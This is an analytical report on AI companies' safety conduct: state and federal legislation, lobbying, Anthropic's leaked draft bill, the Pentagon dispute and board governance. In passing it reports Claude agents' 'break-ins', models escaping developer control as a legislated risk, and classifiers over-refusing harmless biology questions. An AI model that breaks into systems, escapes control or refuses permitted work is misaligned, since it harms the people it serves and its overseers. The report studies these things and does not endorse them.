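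In an October 2026 post reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and that other parties to the negotiations blocked it. Lawmakers did drop a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote, but the negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic asked for.

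Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is more mixed. After the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law when she signed it in December. Amodei's June essay lists the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic helped pass, but doesn't mention Clark's criticism of the stronger version.

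By 2026 the two companies' positions were much closer. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before the legislature passed it in May. OpenAI had opposed another state's safety bill less than two years earlier. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* explains that the Illinois bill built on the California and New York laws and added an independent auditor, who reviews whether a developer is following its own policies.

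Amodei was pleased that Anthropic's peers had "come around to the same positions" that it had advocated for years. That may be an example of his race to the top, but companies also had less reason to oppose the later laws. A company that already had to publish a framework in California had little more to do when Illinois required one too, and consistent state laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before any state had such a law, so its support is better evidence of conviction than OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill.

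The companies still disagreed about liability. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed another Illinois bill, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes if they had published safety reports.

### Should federal law override the states?

The companies were more sharply divided over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both asked the Trump administration for federal action against a patchwork of state rules. Later that spring, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta and others were urging the Senate to pass it.

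Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in The New York Times on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he asked Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) notes that 17 Republican governors had also objected. Anthropic therefore had many allies outside the industry, but few among its main competitors.

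President Trump soon revived the idea, signing an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, although by June 2026 his administration had not sued a state over one, according to AP. That month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and placed new duties on the leading developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption.

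At about the same time, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside Amodei's essay, said Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". It called for "surgical" preemption that would leave matters such as child safety to the states.

### Lobbying and election money

American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government.

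| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.28 million | $0.72 million | About $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.76 million | About $3.0 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | About $26.3 million |

Google's parent company also spends well over $10 million a year. These totals cover all of a company's lobbying, including on privacy, competition and children's safety for Meta and Google. The disclosures name bills, but companies do not have to state their positions on them. Anthropic and OpenAI each increased their spending about elevenfold in two years and spent almost the same amount in 2025, although they disagreed about preemption. The amounts show that both companies came to see Washington as important, but not what either wanted from it.

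Election donations are more revealing, because the groups that receive them take sides.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | What the group wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | One national set of rules in place of state laws |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards |
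| Meta | Its own campaign groups | About $65 million, as reported in February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |

Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President Trump. These were personal donations, and OpenAI did not contribute. As of February 2026, Google had no comparable AI campaign group.

Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, while Public First Action supported him. Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI had welcomed the act in a press statement in December, but its president, Brockman, was one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future. Brockman may disagree with his company, or OpenAI may have welcomed a law that it could no longer stop. Either way, the donations are better evidence than the statement of what at least one of OpenAI's leaders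 wanted.

Anthropic's $20 million donation went to the side its public statements suggested it would support. It also put the company at odds with the White House, which had attacked Anthropic for supporting state laws. But the donation was small for the company, at about 0.014 percent of the $141 billion it has raised.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had advocated since June, calling them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

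Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

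The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft explicitly prohibited any other federal department or official from suspending a model.

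*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft and introduced in July. Both bills would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI but leave child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

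Critics thought Anthropic's draft offered too little in exchange for overriding these laws. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

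The word "imminent" could have mattered as much as the thresholds. If evaluators thought a model had a 2 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic within a year, and the epidemic would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths. That is 400 times the draft's threshold of 50, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 2 percent chance over a year is not imminent. Anthropic had taken the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds from California's SB 53, where they help define which dangers a company has to plan for and disclose. In the draft, they limited when the government could act.

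The draft also fell short of what Anthropic had asked for in June. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, describes the June framework's precautions against "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the most lenient auditor.

| | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies | Evaluators would certify themselves |
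| Dangerous models | The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks | The Commerce Department would have to convince a judge of an imminent risk |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Congress would override state laws on frontier AI |

If Hashim's account of the evaluators is right, the draft failed Anthropic's test for preemption. But it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its provisions on companies' security and on the dangers of AI that escapes containment or automates AI research.

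### How Anthropic explained the draft

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics on 18 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces most of his reply. Cimino said Anthropic had put the June framework into legislative language and shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see what the framework might look like as a bill.

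He wrote that Anthropic still wanted preemption to be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. One reason he gave for including preemption was that some members of Congress would not support a safety law that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained.

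Cimino said that the power to block models was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that the government never used it. He noted that the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls in place. Officials had used such powers against two of Anthropic's models in June, so the draft might not have prevented the kind of order that had hurt the company most. Cimino defended the thresholds on the grounds that they were California's, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

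Mowshowitz objected that some mistakes with AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue about it in court later. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Both he and Hashim suspected that Anthropic's recent treatment by the government had left it more worried about being regulated unfairly than about weak regulation of the industry. That is plausible, but Anthropic could also sincerely believe that the power to halt a model needs limits.

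Amodei first responded publicly a few days after the leak, in a post that also described Anthropic's role in SB 53. Calvin had listed the draft among nine decisions he thought showed Anthropic putting other things ahead of safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better and took responsibility, but argued that the company's sacrifices for safety far outweighed its mistakes.

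On 7 December, a week after publishing his own principles for AI legislation, Anthropic's CEO discussed draft federal legislative text that his team had written. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported him as saying that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, and that his team had exceeded the intended scope by producing a complete document. He said that he had not read the draft himself and that its preemption language was too broad. He described it as short of a formal bill, said that Anthropic's position had not changed, and promised to take part in lobbying personally.

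This account is hard to reconcile with the first. In October, Anthropic's spokesperson called the document "this bill" and said that it contained policies Congress should act on. Seven weeks later, Amodei, the company's chief executive, described it as an overreach by staff. Both statements could be sincere if the spokesperson meant the general policies and Amodei meant the wording. But preemption and the power to block models were the most consequential parts of the draft, and their effect depended almost entirely on the wording.

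If Amodei did not read the draft, his beliefs can't have shaped its details directly. Researchers in the upper echelons tradition would look instead at whoever made the decision, here a policy team whose job is to get a bill through Congress. Such a team is likely to give members of Congress what they need to vote for the bill. That fits the structural account, with political pressure in place of commercial competition. But a chief executive chooses what to read, and Amodei evidently did not check a text that could have governed his whole industry before his staff took it to Congress.

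### Does regulation simply suit Anthropic?

Sceptics say Anthropic supports safety laws because a company gains from rules it can already meet. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A leaked draft of Trump's executive order blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Neely (2026) made a milder version of the argument in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, writing that companies tend to propose standards they can meet.

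SB 53 fits this description well. Anthropic had been publishing a safety framework for two years and reports on its models for longer, so the law required little new from it. Compliance also tends to cost small companies proportionally more. If it costs $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.02 percent of that, while one with $100 million pays 10 percent. EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has a similar worry about smaller companies and independent developers.

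However, the laws that Anthropic supported mostly exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and $10 million would be at most 2 percent of that revenue. The rivals that must bear the cost are Anthropic's largest, and Google and Meta can afford lawyers and auditors at least as easily as Anthropic can.

The positions of OpenAI and Google are the best evidence against the argument that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 to gain an advantage over its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks too, so the bill should have suited them almost as well, yet OpenAI lobbied against it and Google did not endorse it. The ability to comply can't by itself explain Anthropic's endorsement. A company seeking an advantage through regulation would also have had good reason to welcome federal preemption, which would have spared it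 from dealing with 50 state governments, but Anthropic opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

Defenders of the capture argument can answer that Anthropic has more to gain than its rivals. Its business customers value a reputation for safety, and publicly supporting safety laws reinforces that reputation. Regulation could also hurt developers of open-weight models, because they can't recall a model after people have downloaded it. Anthropic doesn't release its models this way. The risk to open-weight developers would explain Meta's opposition to SB 1047 better than OpenAI's, since OpenAI also kept the weights of its leading models private.

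The argument is more convincing about what the laws contain. Anthropic gave its clearest support to laws requiring disclosure, which were a small burden for it. It was more reluctant when a law could have stopped it from releasing a model. It asked for SB 1047 to allow less enforcement before harm occurred, one of its founders criticised the RAISE Act while the bill still contained a ban on dangerous releases, and its federal draft made models hard to block. The main exception is the June framework, in which Anthropic asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases. Four months later, its federal draft put many conditions on that power.

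Anthropic can fairly argue for limiting a power to halt models, because officials could abuse it and badly designed rules might bring little safety. But this doesn't explain why its draft let evaluators certify themselves, since stricter standards for evaluators would not have made political abuse any easier. Anthropic's leaders seem to have made the company more willing than its rivals to support safety laws, particularly in 2025, when few other companies would. Their influence on its position is less visible when a law could stop it from selling its products.

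## Choices that cost Anthropic money or political standing

A chief executive loses almost nothing by warning that AI could cause human extinction, so one who cared only about profit could give the same speeches as one who was frightened. A choice that loses money or political favour is better evidence of belief, unless the company gains something else from it, such as reputation, recruits or customers.

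Let c be what a company's leaders expect a choice to cost, b what they expect the company to gain from it in other ways, and v what the safety benefit is worth to them. They will make the choice if v + b > c, so anyone who sees them make it can infer that

v > c − b.

Suppose a company turns down a $300 million contract on safety grounds. If its leaders expected the refusal to win $100 million from other customers, safety must have been worth more than $200 million to them. But leaders who didn't care about safety would also have refused if they expected to win $350 million, so in that case the refusal isn't evidence that they valued safety.

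Whether a choice is good evidence of the leaders' beliefs depends on what they expected at the time, not on the outcome. A refusal that unexpectedly turns out to be profitable can still be good evidence, but a loss that nobody foresaw is not. The value v can also include motives other than fear of catastrophe, such as political conviction or pride.

Amodei's race to the top makes this test harder for Anthropic to pass, because the more recruits and customers its good practices attract, the less its sacrifices reveal about its leaders' beliefs. Dubach (2026) asked in *Two Anthropics* whether safety constrained Anthropic's business or was a "moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that the company is under strong pressure to appear to hold safety values because it wants to keep its staff.

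### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, applied a similar test to Anthropic in October 2026. He was unhappy with how the company had explained its leaked draft bill, and wrote on 19 October that its answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, as Constantin reported. He listed nine things he thought an ordinary competitor might have done. Amodei replied two days later.

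| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks | This was ordinary business that predated his call for slower development |
| Version 3 of the safety policy, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on models used inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
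| A letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and the leaked bill | Anthropic could have handled these better, and he took responsibility |

Calvin acknowledged that the bill contained some good provisions and that Anthropic had later walked back the letter. Amodei said he was a fan of Calvin's investigative work and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily.

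The business items on Calvin's list are real and large. Anthropic confirmed its chip plans in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. More than half of that, at least $4.4 billion, went to research and development, although some of the research was about safety.

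However, these items can't settle the argument. Amodei replied that much of what Calvin criticised follows from the race to the top, a strategy that works far better for a company at the frontier. A leader who believes this will buy as many chips as one who only wants to win. Calvin's other items are more informative, because the strategy doesn't require a company to play down its agents' break-ins when dealing with Congress.

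Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and far outweighed Calvin's examples. They included Anthropic's support for SB 53, the delayed release of Mythos, and the June essay calling for mandatory testing. He also listed the company's dispute with the Pentagon, its biological safeguards, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, its support for limits on exporting chips to China, its long safety reports, and a recent donation of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

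He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every one of them. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices were costly and did not think any was a scheme, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Neither list is a fair sample of Anthropic's conduct, because a critic wrote one and the chief executive wrote the other.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

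In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and the Pentagon later negotiated over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

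Anthropic was willing to do military work. Claude was already running on classified networks, and Amodei wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to using current AI to control them because he thought it was not reliable enough. He opposed mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values.

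On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use a Cold War law to compel its cooperation, if Amodei refused. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

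The government normally reserves that label for suppliers it fears could sabotage its systems. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, so it put far more than one contract at risk. Anthropic sued in March in San Francisco and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations.

The courts have disagreed about the two designations. The San Francisco judge suspended one in March and ruled against it in August, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent national-security work that the department thought its contract allowed. Anthropic disagreed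 and said it was considering further review (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work.

The Pentagon's lawyers argued that Anthropic might act on its convictions even against an important customer, and two judges accepted that argument. This stated fear is a small piece of evidence for the view that leaders' beliefs explain how AI companies handle safety.

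### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's deadline. Altman had said he shared Anthropic's two limits, and he opposed the designation. But OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing laws and Pentagon policies to enforce the limits. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

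He also told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on military operations such as the strikes on Iran and the invasion of Venezuela, according to a transcript that CNBC reviewed and Techdirt quoted.

Axios had reported a few days before the deadline that xAI accepted "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly said that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful operations.

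OpenAI and Google therefore got language resembling Anthropic's limits, while the government kept the power to decide what those limits allowed. Anthropic could probably have reached a similar compromise. The practical difference between that compromise and Anthropic's own limits might be small if officials interpret the law strictly, but it could be very large if they don't, because American law was not written with AI in mind. For instance, agencies can legally buy large amounts of personal data, and AI lets them analyse data on millions of people at once.

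### What the refusal cost

Losing the contract was a small loss. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have been only 1.4 percent of it. The designation was a much bigger danger. Anthropic's finance chief told the court in March that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because customers with government work might drop Claude. A company suing for relief has a reason to make the harm sound large, and Anthropic's revenue grew quickly that year, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

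Anthropic also gained from refusing. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps that weekend, overtaking ChatGPT, and dozens of OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Amodei could have expected some goodwill from recruits, but he probably did not expect enough new subscribers to make up for the government blacklisting the company, particularly since most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses.

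Amodei might have hoped that Hegseth was bluffing. With a 30 percent chance that the threat was real and a possible loss of $3 billion, for example, the expected cost would still have been $900 million, more than four times the value of the contract. Amodei also kept to his position after Hegseth carried out the threat.

However, the refusal is weak evidence of how much he would give up to prevent a misaligned AI from causing human extinction. It fits well with a different worry he has long had, that governments could use AI to seize power.

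### Biological safeguards

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. Amodei says the company made them strict because trials of how much its models could help had produced worrying results, and because it had seen and blocked possible attempts at misuse. He says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

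Amodei wrote in January 2026 that classifiers accounted for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. At 5 percent, classifiers would have cost at most $150 million in those six months, and probably less, since the percentage applied only to some models. Anthropic has not published how many customers it lost.

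The company has also spent money testing these safeguards. Between April and September, it paid outsiders to look for ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, and it built an automated system to do the same job. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system matched the outside participants' combined findings almost three months before the company's target date.

Anthropic would have had some reason to use strong biology filters even if its leaders cared only about money, because a biological attack planned with Claude could destroy the company. But such an attack is unlikely in any given year, while the filters anger biologists every day, so a manager thinking about the next quarter would probably choose weaker ones.

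Some of the lost business also came from poor classifiers. When a classifier blocks a cancer researcher's harmless question, the company loses money without making anyone safer. Anthropic's sacrifice was accepting so many false alarms until better classifiers were ready in September 2026, although it could have loosened the old ones sooner.

Anthropic may be stricter, but OpenAI made a similar choice and accepted the same kind of cost. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as a high biological risk and added safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

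### Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by businesses based in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and Amodei later wrote of "several hundred million". Anthropic's annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6 percent, a much larger share than the Pentagon contract represented the following February.

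OpenAI had already blocked access from mainland China in 2024, and Google did not offer Gemini there. Anthropic's rule went further because it also covered Chinese-owned companies in places like Singapore.

The rule also had business advantages. Developers can train a model on the answers of a better one, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. Refusing Chinese-owned customers made such copying somewhat harder. If Anthropic's leaders expected the rule to protect even a few weeks of the company's lead, that could have been worth more than the lost sales. The rule was also in line with political opinion in Washington. It fits Amodei's belief that authoritarian states must not get ahead in AI, but a leader without that belief could have made the same decision.

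Anthropic's support for export controls raises a similar problem, because keeping advanced chips out of China holds back the company's Chinese competitors. Amodei argued in a statement published by Anthropic that filling China's data centres with American chips threatened American leadership more than any state AI law did. The position probably lost the company some goodwill at Nvidia, which sells those chips and has invested in Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had stopped supporting the controls, although it would gain from them in much the same way.

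### The warning to investors

Anthropic warned prospective investors in its S-1 filing that its positions on safety could bring political backlash. This warning does not prove that its leaders expected backlash. Lawyers list a wide range of possible problems in the risk section of an S-1, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions.

This risk was real, though. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and three weeks before the filing Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’* (2026). Five days before the filing, Amodei still publicly defended the company's support for AI laws and its dispute with the Pentagon, although he could have softened his tone in the weeks before the share sale.

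The warning also shows why political harm is hard to measure. Opposing the Trump administration hurt Anthropic politically while Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House. After the November midterms, the same record could win favour with the Democrats who will run Congress from January. Anthropic did not know the election result when it refused Hegseth's terms in February or endorsed SB 53 in 2025, so the result should not count against those decisions as evidence of its leaders' beliefs, though it does make the company's later statements weaker evidence.

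### Which choices survive the objection

Most of Amodei's nine choices have a plausible business explanation. Detailed safety reports reassure corporate customers, and the June essay did Anthropic little harm because Congress had not acted on it. The stock donation is a real loss to shareholders, but it does not make Claude safer. Business reasons only partly explain the biological safeguards, the Chinese sales rule, the support for SB 53 and the delay to Mythos. How far they explain the last two depends on how much Anthropic expected supporting SB 53 to improve its reputation and how short of chips it was when it delayed Mythos.

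Of these choices, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is the best evidence that leaders' beliefs matter. Four companies held similar contracts with the Pentagon, which made nearly the same demand of all of them within a few months. The other three accepted, but Anthropic refused even though it faced the most explicit threat. If competition and government pressure determined what companies do regardless of who leads them, Anthropic should have accepted too.

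The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic refused in order to keep its staff. Many of them joined because of the company's values and might have left if Amodei had given in, and losing a few dozen leading researchers could have hurt Anthropic more than losing the Pentagon. In that case, the refusal would still reflect beliefs, but the staff's as much as Amodei's.

No rival made a comparable sacrifice over the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but Google had made one earlier. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. It then withdrew from bidding for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. Those principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. Under the same chief executive, Sundar Pichai,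 Google dropped that pledge in February 2025 and accepted the Pentagon's terms the following year.

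## Who can overrule a company's leader

Google reversed its position on Pentagon work under the same chief executive. Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each changed their leader or how much power their leader has. If leaders' beliefs matter, safety conduct at these companies should have changed as well.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had almost complete formal power, because OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company, and investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

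Altman still returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it. The crisis had also put in doubt employees' plans to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

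The directors could legally have refused to take him back, but they would then have controlled a company with few staff and an angry main supplier of computing power. Their right to dismiss a chief executive gave them little power unless enough people would stay without him.

The episode is much weaker evidence about safety. An independent review found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because directors can't supervise safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. But neither account describes an attempt to stop a particular model.

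Nobody else ran OpenAI long enough to handle safety differently, so the crisis changed only Altman's power. Six months later, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week and broke up the Superalignment team. The belief account would predict this if the old directors had been restraining him. However, OpenAI also published its first safety framework a month after the crisis, and Google, which had no such crisis, later fell behind on a safety report. Competition could explain much of what OpenAI did in 2024 even if Altman's power had stayed the same.

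### Departures and a new structure

OpenAI's safety researchers could also threaten to leave, but there were far fewer of them. Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. Sutskever and Jan Leike followed in May, after OpenAI had failed to give their team the computing power it had promised. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August to work on alignment, although he said OpenAI's leaders had supported such work. In October Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI dissolved his team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI.

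A company stops working if 700 people leave at once, but it can replace a few dozen who leave over a year. The staff who remain after those gradual departures are probably less inclined to object next time.

Investors and state officials had more success. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut a $40 billion funding round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's control over the business, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a more conventional structure without the old cap on investors' profits. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and owns 26 percent of it.

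According to Stokel-Walker, an agreement with California's attorney general lets OpenAI's foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

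The first of these powers resembles the one that failed in 2023, when the board also had the legal right to act. The committee's power may be easier to use, because employees who would resign to save their chief executive's job probably wouldn't resign over a two-month delay to a model. But the committee depends on the foundation's directors, many of whom also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, are partly exempt from this conflict. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano can observe the business's board but not vote on it.

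The arrangement may not last. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

### OpenAI postpones its listing

On 12 September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the company had a lot to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" and to work out how industry and governments could work together.

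If safety was Altman's main reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO, he put it ahead of a large sum of money and let Anthropic list first. But he was promising only a short delay, since less than four months of the year remained. He also had a commercial reason to wait. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, note that fears of an AI catastrophe had grown in the preceding days. Frightened investors might have paid less for the shares. OpenAI still has to answer to investors while it stays private, as SoftBank's terms show. But it doesn't have to publish a filing like Anthropic's, so outsiders will know less about what its investors can demand.

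### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 changed who has power over its leaders. The company was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against profit. This protects leaders who want to give up money for safety but does little to compel leaders who don't. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to weigh the mission, not members of the public who might suffer in a catastrophe.

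Anthropic divides the votes among several groups.

| Group | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | No authority over strategy or daily management |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1 percent of general votes, enough to fill the other three seats | They have to agree among themselves |
| Other employees | Vote on a few specified matters | They lose this vote if they join a rival |
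| Public shareholders | Cast 49.9 percent of general votes | The founders can outvote them |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Share in the profits | No vote on general matters |

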